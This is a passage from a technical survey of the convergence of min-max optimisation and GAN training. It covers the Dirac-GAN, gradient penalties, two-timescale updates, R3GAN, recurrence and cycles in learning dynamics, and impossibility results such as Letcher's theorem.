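Gradient evaluations take much less computation than solving linear systems, so a method that needs only gradients would be preferable. In 2023, Chae, Kim and Kim formally posed the question of whether any first-order method converges only to local minimax points. GDA with a large τ does not, because the required ratio depends on the game and degenerate points can attract at every ratio.

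*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) offered a partial solution by combining look-ahead gradients with unequal learning rates. Its guarantee concerns points that satisfy necessary second-order conditions for local minimaxity. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) points out that a point can satisfy such conditions without being a local minimax point.

A small change to the earlier degenerate example shows why. The functions

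x²/2 + xy − y⁴ and x²/2 + xy + y⁴

have the same first and second derivatives at the origin, so their Jacobians there are identical and GDA converges to both. For the function with −y⁴, the origin is a local Nash equilibrium. For the function with +y⁴, it is not even a local minimax point. No test that uses only second derivatives at the origin can distinguish them, although comparing f(0, y) with f(0, 0) for a single small y does so immediately.

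*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (November 2026) gives a partial answer with a method that supplements gradients with comparisons of this kind, between pairs of function values. Each comparison takes two evaluations of f. The method converges locally to every non-degenerate *calm* local minimax point. A point is calm if, for small moves in x, y must readjust by at most a constant multiple of the distance x has moved. From any start that is not already a fixed point, with probability 1 the method restarts only finitely many times and then converges to a calm local minimax point.

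The general question remains open for local minimax points that are degenerate or not calm. Even when training converges in the limit, it may also be slow. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate first-order Nash point is PPAD-hard when each variable lies between 0 and 1.

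## Local convergence of GANs: small solvable models and gradient penalties

At the equilibrium of a GAN that can match its data, f_xx is zero, so the result that strict local Nash equilibria attract training does not apply. Whether training converges to this equilibrium depends on how the discriminator behaves near it, and a two-parameter model is enough to work this out.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced the Dirac-GAN, whose name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Every real sample is at 0, every generated sample is at θ, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score ψs. A high score means that the discriminator takes the sample to be generated. The generator chooses θ to lower, and the discriminator chooses ψ to raise,

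L = f(ψθ) + f(0).

The original GAN uses the logistic loss f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), for which f′(0) = ½ and f″(0) = −¼. The Wasserstein GAN uses f(t) = t, which turns the Dirac-GAN into the familiar game xy. In both cases f′ is never zero, so θ = ψ = 0 is the only point where both gradients vanish. This point is a Nash equilibrium because L stays constant if either player moves alone.

The GDA flow with equal learning rates is

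dθ/dt = −f′(θψ) ψ, dψ/dt = f′(θψ) θ.

The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ(−f′ψ) + 2ψ(f′θ) = 0, so every trajectory is a circle around the equilibrium, whatever the loss. The loss affects only the speed of travel. At the equilibrium the Jacobian is

[ 0, −f′(0) ; f′(0), 0 ],

with eigenvalues ±i f′(0). Under the logistic loss, a small circle takes 4π ≈ 12.6 time units.

The players circle because the discriminator reacts too late. If θ is positive, the discriminator increases ψ, which pushes the generator towards 0. But ψ is largest when the generator arrives, so the generator overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side. Even if the generator starts exactly on the data, nothing flattens the discriminator's slope, because L does not depend on ψ when θ = 0.

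As in the game xy, simultaneous updates spiral outwards at any step size h, with each update multiplying θ² + ψ² by 1 + h²f′(θψ)². Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles when they simulated alternating updates. Extra discriminator steps do not make training converge. Neither does changing the timescale ratio τ, because the eigenvalues become ±i f′(0)√τ, which are still imaginary.

The non-saturating generator, which raises f(−ψθ) instead, has the same eigenvalues but behaves slightly better. For the logistic loss,

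d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = −2θψ tanh(θψ/2),

which is never positive. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this flow converges, with a distance from equilibrium that shrinks like 1/√t. From a distance of 1, it takes about 800 time units to reach 0.1 and 80,000 to reach 0.01. Simultaneous steps of fixed size do not get there at all. At h = 0.1, their outward drift balances the inward pull at a distance of about 0.45.

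### Adding a gradient penalty

A penalty on the discriminator's slope supplies the missing reason to flatten. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions, which simplify an earlier penalty by Roth and colleagues:

R1 = (γ/2) E[‖∇_s D(s)‖²] over real samples,

R2 = (γ/2) E[‖∇_s D(s)‖²] over generated samples.

The discriminator subtracts the penalty from its objective, and the generator's update stays the same. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2 and add −γψ to dψ/dt. The equilibrium does not move, because the penalty is zero at ψ = 0. The Jacobian there becomes

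[ 0, −f′(0) ; f′(0), −γ ],

with eigenvalues

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both real parts are negative for every γ > 0, so small enough steps converge locally. With the logistic loss:

| γ | Eigenvalues | Long-run time to halve the distance | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | never | no step size works |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | 13.7 | 0.4 |

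At γ = 0.2 the players still spiral, but their distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 72 per cent per turn. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training again, because it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator receives only a small gradient.

In this model the flow also converges from any starting point. With the penalty, θ² + ψ² changes at the rate −2γψ², so it never increases. It stops decreasing only when ψ = 0, and ψ can stay at zero only if θ is zero too. For networks, the known guarantees for these penalties are only local.

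### Other ways to stabilise the discriminator

The Dirac-GAN makes it easy to compare several stabilising methods by what they add to the discriminator's velocity:

| Method | Extra term in dψ/dt near the equilibrium | Converges with small fixed steps? |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | none | no |
| R1 or R2 | −γψ | yes |
| Instance noise, logistic loss | −(σ²/2)ψ | yes |
| Weight clipping | none until ψ reaches its limit | no |
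| WGAN-GP | γ(g − ψ) if ψ > 0; −γ(g + ψ) if ψ < 0 | no |

*Instance noise* means adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to both real and generated samples. A sloped discriminator then scores noisy samples wrongly even when the generator matches the data, so reducing the slope improves the discriminator's objective. The noise adds the term 2f″(0)σ²ψ, which makes noise with σ² = 2 equivalent to a penalty with γ = 1. Under the Wasserstein loss, f″ is zero, so the noise has no effect on the average gradients.

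The original Wasserstein GAN limited the discriminator's slope by *weight clipping*. Suppose clipping keeps ψ between −1 and 1. The best ψ is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so it jumps as the generator passes the data, but gradient steps change ψ only gradually. Within the limits the game is still ψθ, and the flow circles the origin. A trajectory that starts outside the circle of radius 1 slides along the limit and ends up on that circle.

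*WGAN-GP* replaces clipping with a penalty of (γ/2)(‖∇_s D‖ − g)², where g is usually 1. This "one-centred" penalty pulls the slope towards 1 or −1, although the slope is 0 at equilibrium. However close the players get to equilibrium, each step moves ψ by about hγg, so they cannot settle there. Mescheder and colleagues proved that neither Wasserstein method converges with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. They noted that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might restore convergence.

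### Local stability for networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had already proved a positive result for a broad class of GANs. Their theorem makes four assumptions about an equilibrium and the other equilibria close to it:

1. The GAN is realizable, the generator matches the data, and the discriminator scores every real sample zero.
2. f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative.
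3. Two measures of distance from equilibrium curve upwards in every direction, except directions in which they are locally constant. For the discriminator, the measure is its average squared score on real data. For the generator, it is the squared size of the gradient that the equilibrium discriminator would receive.
4. All nearby generators have the same support as the data, meaning that their samples cover the same set of points.

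The flow then converges exponentially fast from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. The result also holds for the non-saturating generator, which has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium.

With the generator's weights listed first, the Jacobian has the form

J = [ 0, −Bᵀ ; B, −Q ].

The generator's own block is zero because f_xx is zero. B describes how the discriminator's gradient changes when the generator moves. Q describes how strongly the discriminator returns to zero by itself. It equals −2f″(0) times the average of ∇_ψD ∇_ψDᵀ over real data, where ψ now stands for all the discriminator's weights.

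Suppose Q is positive definite and B has full column rank, so that every generator move changes the discriminator's gradient. Take an eigenvector of length 1 with generator part a and discriminator part b. The real part of its eigenvalue is −b̄ᵀQb, which is negative unless b = 0. If b were 0, the second row of J would give Ba = 0 and therefore a = 0, but an eigenvector cannot be zero. All real parts are therefore negative. The discriminator damps its own movement, and it also damps the generator's, because any generator move changes the discriminator's gradient. If Q or B is degenerate, assumption 3 ensures that the flat directions lead only to equivalent equilibria, and the argument applies to the remaining directions.

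Nagarajan and Kolter illustrated this with data uniform on [−1, 1], a generator az with z uniform on the same interval, and a discriminator ws². The equilibrium is a = 1, w = 0. For the logistic loss, Q = 1/10 and B has size 1/3, which gives eigenvalues −0.05 ± 0.33i, so training spirals in. For the Wasserstein loss f″(0) = 0, so Q vanishes and the flow cycles forever. (The supports differ slightly when a is not 1. The theorem also holds under a weaker condition that covers this case, since the discriminator w = 0 scores every point zero, not only the real data.)

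The Dirac-GAN violates assumption 4 because a generator with θ ≠ 0 shares no samples with the data. The discriminator ψs is zero on the data for every slope ψ, so Q = 0 and nothing damps ψ.

Equal supports may also help very little in practice. Suppose the real samples follow N(0, 0.01) and the generated ones N(θ, 0.01), with the same discriminator. The supports are equal and the theorem applies, but the eigenvalues are −0.0025 ± 0.5i. Even with the best step size, simultaneous training takes about 55,000 steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium. This matters for images, which probably lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space.

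Mescheder and colleagues removed the support assumption by adding R1 or R2. The penalty adds a term to Q that damps changes in the discriminator's slope at the data, even when its scores there stay the same. Their theorem still requires realizability and the same condition on f. The discriminator must be zero in a small neighbourhood of the data and able to detect every small change in the generator's distribution to first order. The curvature condition now applies to the average of D² + ‖∇_s D‖². Under these assumptions, both simultaneous and alternating GDA converge locally at an exponential rate if the steps are small enough. A variant of the theorem covers the Wasserstein loss.

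The theorem also allows for the redundancy of network weights. It proves convergence to the family of equivalent equilibria rather than to a single point, provided the family is smooth and the other directions are not degenerate.

The realizability assumption is harder to remove. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a version of the theorem without it, but the discriminator must be linear in its weights and, at equilibrium, score both real and generated samples zero, so it cannot tell them apart. Neither theorem shows that a given GAN has a suitable equilibrium, or that training from random weights gets close enough to converge to one.

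### How much depends on the discriminator

The circles in the Dirac-GAN are partly due to its very simple discriminator. If D(s) = ψe^s instead, a nonzero ψ gives the real data a nonzero score, and training the discriminator moves that score back toward zero. Under the logistic loss, the eigenvalues without any penalty are −0.25 ± 0.43i, so training converges locally. Mescheder and colleagues call equilibria of this kind *full-rank solutions*.

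They also describe *energy solutions*, where the discriminator forms a valley around the data. With D(s) = ψ₁s² + ψ₂s, every point with θ = 0, ψ₂ = 0 and ψ₁ > 0 is an equilibrium that attracts the flow. The discriminator rates samples on either side of the data as more likely to be fake, so the generator moves back towards the data. But if ψ₁ is large, training with a fixed step size can overshoot the valley and become unstable.

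A model with one parameter per player cannot predict whether a network will cycle, because either kind of discriminator may be available to the network. In the 2018 experiments on two-dimensional data, small networks trained without a penalty or with WGAN-GP reached energy solutions. Networks trained with R1 or R2 learned discriminators close to zero around the data, as the theory predicts, and matched the data slightly better.

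WGAN-GP also performed well on CIFAR-10, even though it fails on the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues suggested that either it had found an energy or full-rank solution, or it was circling so close to the equilibrium that the images did not suffer. On harder image sets, including all 1,000 ImageNet classes, unregularised training soon produced only a few kinds of image, whereas training with R1 remained stable. The Dirac-GAN cannot reproduce that failure because its data consist of a single point and so have no variety.

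### What the two-timescale theorem assumes

Another approach keeps the objective unchanged and lets the discriminator learn faster than the generator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) applied a 1997 theorem by Borkar to this method. The theorem requires bounded weights, gradient noise with zero mean and bounded variance, and gradients that change at a bounded rate, which excludes ReLU networks. Both learning rates must also shrink on a suitable schedule, while the ratio τ of the discriminator's rate to the generator's grows without limit.

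The most demanding assumption is that both players' flows have attractors. For each fixed generator x, the discriminator's flow must have an asymptotically stable point y*(x), which varies with x at a bounded rate. The generator's flow must also have an asymptotically stable point x* when the discriminator stays at y*(x). Training then converges to (x*, y*(x*)) with probability 1, subject to a further condition if the attractors are only local. The theorem thus assumes much of the stability that Nagarajan and Kolter set out to prove.

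Heusel and colleagues' assumptions do not guarantee that the limit is a local Nash equilibrium, although they described it as one. In the earlier example f = −x² + 5xy − y², the origin satisfies their assumption about attractors and is a local minimax point, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium.

The Dirac-GAN with the logistic loss does not meet the assumption. For any fixed θ other than 0, the discriminator can always gain by making its slope steeper, so ψ grows forever and has no attractor. Mescheder and colleagues confirmed in simulations that unequal learning rates did not help. Heusel and colleagues suggested weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to ensure that attractors exist. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on ψ is the same as R1, so the penalty provides the stability and the unequal learning rates are unnecessary.

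Separate learning rates improved image quality on several datasets in the 2017 experiments. Heusel and colleagues measured quality with a new metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower values are better. It compares the statistics of real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained image classifier. Like the Inception score, FID does not measure whether the players have reached an equilibrium.

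### R3GAN: a relativistic loss with two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, used the theory of gradient penalties to build a simpler image generator, R3GAN. They started from a *relativistic* loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one:

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(s))].

Comparing samples in pairs is meant to prevent mode dropping, where the generator leaves out whole categories of data. A classic discriminator may separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then do well by moving its samples just across it. Pairing maintains a boundary near each real sample. Sun and colleagues had already shown that this loss has no bad local minima corresponding to dropped modes.

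A good loss landscape does not ensure that gradient training converges. In the Dirac-GAN, D(θ) − D(0) = ψθ, so the relativistic objective is f(ψθ). This differs from the classic objective only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues proved that training converges locally with R1, R2 or both, under nearly the same assumptions as the theorem for the classic loss. With the relativistic loss, the discriminator may take any constant value on the data, since only differences in score matter.

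Huang and colleagues found that R1 alone was not enough to stabilize training in practice. They trained small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the classic and relativistic losses, and values of γ from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this under the relativistic loss. Adding R2 made training stable under both losses. The generator then produced all 1,000 combinations with the relativistic loss and 693 with the classic loss.

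In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples. R1 acts only on real samples, so it does little to control the discriminator elsewhere while the two distributions are far apart. The local theorem does not apply that early in training. The Dirac-GAN could not have predicted either result, because R1 and R2 are identical in that model, and so are the two losses.

The final R3GAN covered all 1,000 combinations and also achieved good FID scores:

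| Dataset | R3GAN | An earlier GAN | A diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 (LDM) |
| FFHQ faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 3.32 (StyleGAN2) | 2.39 (EDM) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 + ADA) | 2.48 (VP) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 (BigGAN-deep) | 2.23 (EDM) |

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps. Those in the table ran their networks between 35 and 200 times per image, while R3GAN ran its network once. StyleGAN-XL, another GAN, had even lower FIDs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its discriminator uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can make its FID misleadingly low.

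Most of the improvement came from the network architecture rather than directly from the loss. In shorter runs on the larger face images, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. The new loss reduced this to 11.65, and a modern architecture then lowered it to 7.05, compared with 7.52 for the full StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. R3GAN's images were more varied than earlier GANs' images, though sometimes slightly less varied than diffusion models' images. The tests did not include high-resolution ImageNet or text-to-image generation, where others have since trained larger adversarial generators.

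### Damping the generator instead

The methods that worked so far damp the discriminator, but damping the generator can also stop the cycling. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) does this with a running average of the generator's weights. GAN developers commonly keep such an average to produce the final images, but it normally doesn't affect training. Self-distillation penalizes the generator when its images differ from those of the averaged generator.

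In the Dirac-GAN this adds a third variable, the average φ. With c = f′(0), penalty weight α, learning rates η_G and η_D, and averaging rate η_φ, the linearised flow is

dθ/dt = −η_G(cψ + α(θ − φ)), dψ/dt = η_D cθ, dφ/dt = η_φ(θ − φ).

The eigenvalues λ are the roots of

λ³ + (η_Gα + η_φ)λ² + η_Dη_Gc²λ + η_Dη_Gη_φc² = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all three roots have negative real parts if every coefficient is positive and the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the constant term. Here the product exceeds the constant term by η_Dη_G²c²α, which is positive whenever α > 0. Any positive penalty therefore makes the equilibrium locally stable if the three rates are also positive.

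Convergence can still be slow, because the average also has to reach the equilibrium. With c = ½, α = η_G = η_D = 1 and η_φ = 0.01, the slowest eigenvalue is about −0.0104, so the distance to the equilibrium takes about 66 time units to halve, compared with 1.4 for R1 with γ = 1.

On face images at 256 × 256, self-distillation lowered the FID of ProjectedGAN from 3.90 to 3.15 and that of StyleGAN2-ADA from 4.00 to 3.50, but increased training time by more than half. It slightly raised the FID of StyleNAT, a transformer-based GAN, from 2.17 to 2.27. Nowinowski and Krawiec acknowledge that their proof covers only the linearised Dirac-GAN with a quadratic penalty, whereas the image experiments used nonlinear networks, noisy gradients and a penalty based on a pretrained vision network.

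## Cycles, spurious attractors and topological limits: constructed counterexamples

The convergence proofs for GANs apply only near an equilibrium. Farther away, training can keep returning to its starting point indefinitely or settle into a cycle that contains no solution, and some games have no acceptable point where training could stop. Researchers have built small games that show each of these failures, most with only one variable per player.

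### Recurrence

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that behaviour similar to the circles in f = xy occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, provided that some equilibrium gives every option positive probability. The paper studies *regularised learning*, in which each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far and chooses the mix of options that maximises the expected total minus a penalty h on the mix. In continuous time, almost every trajectory is *Poincaré recurrent*, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

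In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. If h is the negative entropy of the mix, regularised learning gives

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along this flow. It is largest at the equilibrium, p = q = ½, where it equals 0.0625. If the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the product stays at 0.04, so they never reach the equilibrium.

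The general conserved quantity is

C = Σ [h_i*(y_i) − y_i·x_i*],

where the sum runs over the two players, y_i is player i's list of totals and x_i* is its equilibrium mix. The term h_i*(y_i) is the largest value of y_i·x_i − h_i(x_i) over all mixes x_i. In matching pennies, C is −½ times the logarithm of the product above.

The rate of change of C is the sum of the two players' current payoffs minus the sum of what their equilibrium mixes would earn against the opponent's current mix. The first sum is zero because the game is zero-sum. The second is also zero when the equilibrium uses every option, because each player's equilibrium mix then earns that player's equilibrium payoff against any opposing mix, and the two equilibrium payoffs sum to zero.

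Recurrence also requires the flow to preserve volume. Each player's totals change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's mix, so a region of starting points can change shape but not volume. If the flow carries a small region forward, its copies at equal intervals of time therefore all have the same volume. Because C is constant, these copies stay within a bounded space (once each total is measured relative to one of the others), so two of them must eventually overlap. Running the flow backwards from the overlap shows that some points of the original region return to it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets C as an energy that measures the players' total distance from the equilibrium.

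If no equilibrium uses every option, C falls until the players have abandoned the options that no equilibrium uses. They then cycle among the rest. If the game's only equilibrium is pure, each player is left with one option, so the players converge to that equilibrium.

The players' average behaviour can converge even when their play is recurrent. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that after time t, a player's average payoff falls short of its best fixed option's by at most a constant divided by t. The duality gap of the time-averaged mixes is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, and for matching pennies with the entropy penalty it is at most 1.39/t.

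Neural networks choose weights, which affect the game only through the networks' outputs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, modelled this with *hidden bilinear games*. The players' weights pass through smooth functions F and G, and the outputs enter a bilinear game:

f(x, y) = F(x)ᵀ U G(y).

A simple example is f = (s(x) − ½)(s(y) − ½), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. This game is not convex-concave in x and y, but its GDA flow with τ = 1 conserves

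cosh x + cosh y, where cosh t = (eᵗ + e^(−t))/2.

The players therefore follow closed level curves of cosh x + cosh y around the equilibrium at the origin. Simultaneous GDA steps move outwards, as they do for f = xy, because each step is tangent to one of these curves and cosh x + cosh y is convex.

Flokas and colleagues proved that when each player has two options, every orbit from a "safe" start is periodic. A start is safe if neither player begins at a stationary point of its own output function and each can reach its equilibrium output by following that function's gradient. Even a player with many weights moves along a single curve in weight space, and the opponent affects only its speed and direction along that curve. The dynamics therefore reduce to two numbers, the players' outputs. With more options, the flow is Poincaré recurrent if a separate set of weights controls each option's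 probability through a sigmoid.

Training from an unsafe start can converge to outputs that are not the equilibrium. Suppose the payoff is (a − ½)(b − ½), where a and b are the outputs of the minimising and maximising players. If the first player's weights are stuck at a local maximum where a = 0.4, the second player gains by lowering b, perhaps to a local minimum of 0.3. The first player would then gain by raising a, but no small change to its weights does this. Both players stop there, although the equilibrium outputs are both ½. The set of starting points that lead to this outcome can have positive volume.

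From safe starts in the two-option game, the time averages of the outputs converge to their equilibrium values, but averaging outputs instead of weights may require keeping many past versions of each player. The cycles depend on a quantity being exactly conserved, and a little damping can break them, as the gradient penalty does in the Dirac-GAN. Closed orbits can also occur without a conserved quantity, even under the two-sided PL condition.

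### Attractors without a critical point

Some cycles attract training, so small changes to the game or the training rule do not remove them. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, obtained one by adding a small term to f = xy:

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε > 0.

The GDA flow with τ = 1 is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

Both gradients vanish only at the origin. There f_yy = ε, so f has a local minimum in y, which is the worst point locally for the maximising player. The Jacobian has trace ε, so the origin repels. Away from the origin, x² + y² changes at the rate 2εy²(1 − y²), so the added term pushes the players outwards when |y| is below 1 and inwards when it is above 1. Around a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the outward and inward pushes balance at r = √(4/3), or about 1.15.

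For small ε, every trajectory that starts away from the origin approaches a closed cycle near this circle. The cycle is a *spurious attractor*, an attractor that contains no critical point. The equations are a rescaled version of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation, so the attracting cycle exists for every positive ε. The timescale ratio τ affects the cycle's shape but not its existence.

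Switching to another common training method does not help if the steps shrink towards zero. Hsieh and colleagues analysed every method of the form

z_new = z + γ(V(z) + error),

where z holds both players' positions, V is the GDA velocity and γ is the current step size. This covers stochastic GDA, the extragradient and optimistic methods, and methods that estimate gradients from function values. It also covers alternating updates and rules that give one player several steps per turn. The systematic part of the error vanishes as the steps shrink, so all these methods eventually follow the same flow. If one of them starts close enough to an attractor, it converges to that attractor with a probability that small enough steps can bring as close to 1 as desired.

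Success on f = xy can be misleading, as the extragradient method shows. Its damping is proportional to the step size. Nothing opposes that damping in f = xy, but in this example it must overcome an outward push of fixed strength. Once the steps are smaller than about ε, the damping is too weak and the players end up on the cycle. With larger fixed steps, the method can converge to the origin, where the maximising player's response is locally the worst possible.

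Random gradient noise does not get training out of the cycle, because its effect averages out as the steps shrink. However, noise that is bounded and acts in every direction does make training avoid unstable points and unstable cycles with probability 1. This helps less than in ordinary minimisation, because an unstable cycle can surround a stable solution and keep training away from it.

Hsieh and colleagues illustrated this with

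f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(t) = t²/4 − t⁴/2 + t⁶/6.

A stable point near (0.08, 0.41) lies inside an unstable cycle, which lies inside an attracting cycle. Training that starts outside the unstable cycle goes to the attracting cycle, and noise can also carry players outwards from the stable point. The paper describes the stable point as desirable, but f_yy is about 0.37 there, so it is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point.

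A small change to the example, f = xy + ε(φ(x) − φ(y)), makes the origin a strict local Nash equilibrium for every positive ε. For small ε, averaging around circles as before shows an unstable cycle at a radius of about 0.63 and an attracting one at about 1.41. The equilibrium attracts only players who start inside the inner cycle.

Methods that the theorem does not cover did not reliably do better. In simulations of the first game, Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, converged to the origin. So did consensus optimisation, which adds a term that shrinks the gradients. But the other second-derivative methods that Hsieh and colleagues tested stayed on the cycle.

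The first game does have a mixed equilibrium, with x = 0 and y equal to 1 or −1 with probability ½ each, so methods that train distributions have an equilibrium to aim for. The examples have only two variables. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale GAN training and did not claim that cycles are the main reason it fails.

### Letcher's impossibility theorem

A cleverer algorithm might still avoid these cycles. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can converge in every game and also meet two modest requirements. The theorem covers any rule that computes the next position from earlier ones, including rules that use second derivatives. An algorithm is *reasonable* if:

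1. it stops only at critical points, where both players' gradients are zero;
2. it almost never converges to a strict maximum, a kind of critical point at which each player is at a local worst point of its own loss.

The second requirement lets the user tune settings such as the learning rate to the game. For any bounded region of starting points, there must be settings for which the set of points in it that lead to the strict maximum has zero volume.

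Letcher's counterexample gives each player its own loss to minimise:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + R

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − R

R = ¼[ y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²) ].

The terms that involve both players cancel when the losses are added, but each loss also has terms that depend only on that player's own parameters. A GAN has this structure if each network's loss includes a penalty on its own weights. Both losses tend to infinity as the players move away from the origin in any direction, so neither player benefits from moving away indefinitely. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 make the origin a strict maximum. The terms xy and −xy give the players opposing incentives around it, so the origin is the only point where both gradients vanish.

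This leaves four possible outcomes:

| What the algorithm does | Why it is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|
| Moves off to infinity | both losses become infinite |
| Converges to the origin | both players are at their worst |
| Converges to another point | at least one player still has a nonzero gradient |
| Stays bounded without converging | training never settles |

A single-player problem cannot fail in this way, because a continuous loss that tends to infinity in every direction always has a global minimum. The difficulty therefore lies in the game rather than any particular algorithm. The game does have a first-order Nash point, the origin, but a reasonable algorithm must avoid it.

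Adding a good solution does not guarantee convergence. Letcher modified the game inside a small disc so that the game's only critical point became a strict minimum, where each player is at a strict local minimum of its own loss. For any reasonable algorithm and any fixed, continuous distribution of starting points over a bounded region, a small enough disc makes the probability of finding this minimum arbitrarily low. The losses in this version have a kink along the edge of the disc, as ReLU networks do.

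The main theorem does not extend directly to zero-sum games, because two losses that sum to zero cannot both tend to infinity. For that case, Letcher studied specific methods on

f = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

The origin is again the only critical point. It repels the GDA flow, but the flow moves inwards at distances greater than √3 from the origin. Letcher proved that, for a small enough learning rate, simultaneous and alternating GDA almost surely remain bounded without converging. The same holds for the extragradient and optimistic methods and for several methods that use second derivatives.

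A continuous measure of progress, like the falling loss in ordinary minimisation, is useful for proving convergence. Neither game has such a measure for any reasonable algorithm whose iterates stay bounded and whose next position depends only on its current one.

The theorem does not rule out convergence in narrower classes of games. Some games used in practice may have good solutions that attract training from most starting points, and Letcher left open whether GANs are among them. A game with no equilibrium in pure strategies may also have one when players randomise. In the zero-sum example, if each player chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither gains by deviating.

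### A topological barrier

The shape of the solution set can also be an obstacle. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* shows that if the space of players' positions has no holes and the solution set contains a loop that the set itself does not fill in, no continuous training rule can both leave every first-order Nash point fixed and attract the whole space *uniformly*. A rule is continuous if small changes in the players' positions cause only small changes in their next positions. It attracts uniformly if, for any margin, there is a number of steps after which the players are within that margin of the solution set, wherever they started.

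For example, let the space be a disc and the solution set its rim. Suppose the rule leaves the rim fixed and, after N steps, has moved the entire disc into a thin band around the rim. A loop lying on the rim can shrink continuously to a point within the disc. Applying the N training steps to every stage of this shrinking gives another continuous shrinking, which also starts at the rim and ends at a point. But this one stays inside the band, where a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point, so no such rule can exist.

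The loop can appear in a simple game. Each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, so the space of joint choices is [0, 1]³ × [0, 1]³. With x minimising and y maximising, the payoff is

f(x, y) = −φ(x) − ½‖x − y‖²,

φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂.

The maximising player wants to be as close to x as possible, so every first-order Nash point has y = x. The distance term then has no slope, and x only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising φ on the cube. The points that do so are the centre, (½, ½, ½), and a loop of six edges through the corners

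(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0).

On the first edge, where z = (t, 0, 0), the gradient of φ is (0, t − 1, −t). It has no component along the edge, and its other two components point out of the cube or are zero. The same is true of the other edges. The solution set of the game therefore consists of this loop and an isolated point, with both players at the same place.

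None of these solutions is even a local Nash equilibrium. If x moves slightly along its edge while y stays fixed, φ remains zero and the distance between the players grows, which benefits x. A similar argument rules out the centre. As in the pursuit game, the first-order conditions hold where the player trying to escape has just been caught.

The exact loop is fragile, because adding even a tiny multiple of z₁ to φ gives the first edge a slope, and its interior points are then no longer solutions. The barrier still holds for approximate solutions, the points where a projected gradient step moves the players by no more than a small tolerance. These points include the original loop, and all of them lie close to either the loop or the isolated point. A small enough change to the gradients preserves this structure, provided the tolerance is large enough to absorb the change. The barrier therefore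 holds for a positive-volume set of quadratic games.

But uniform attraction is a strong requirement. With small steps, gradient descent on (x² − 1)² converges to one of the critical points −1, 0 and 1 from every start in [−1, 1], but not uniformly. Nonzero starts very close to 0 take arbitrarily long to leave, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. More generally, a continuous rule that leaves every solution fixed cannot attract a connected space uniformly to a solution set in separate pieces. The isolated point in the quadratic game therefore rules out uniform attraction to the full solution set, even without the loop. The loop matters if the target excludes the isolated point.

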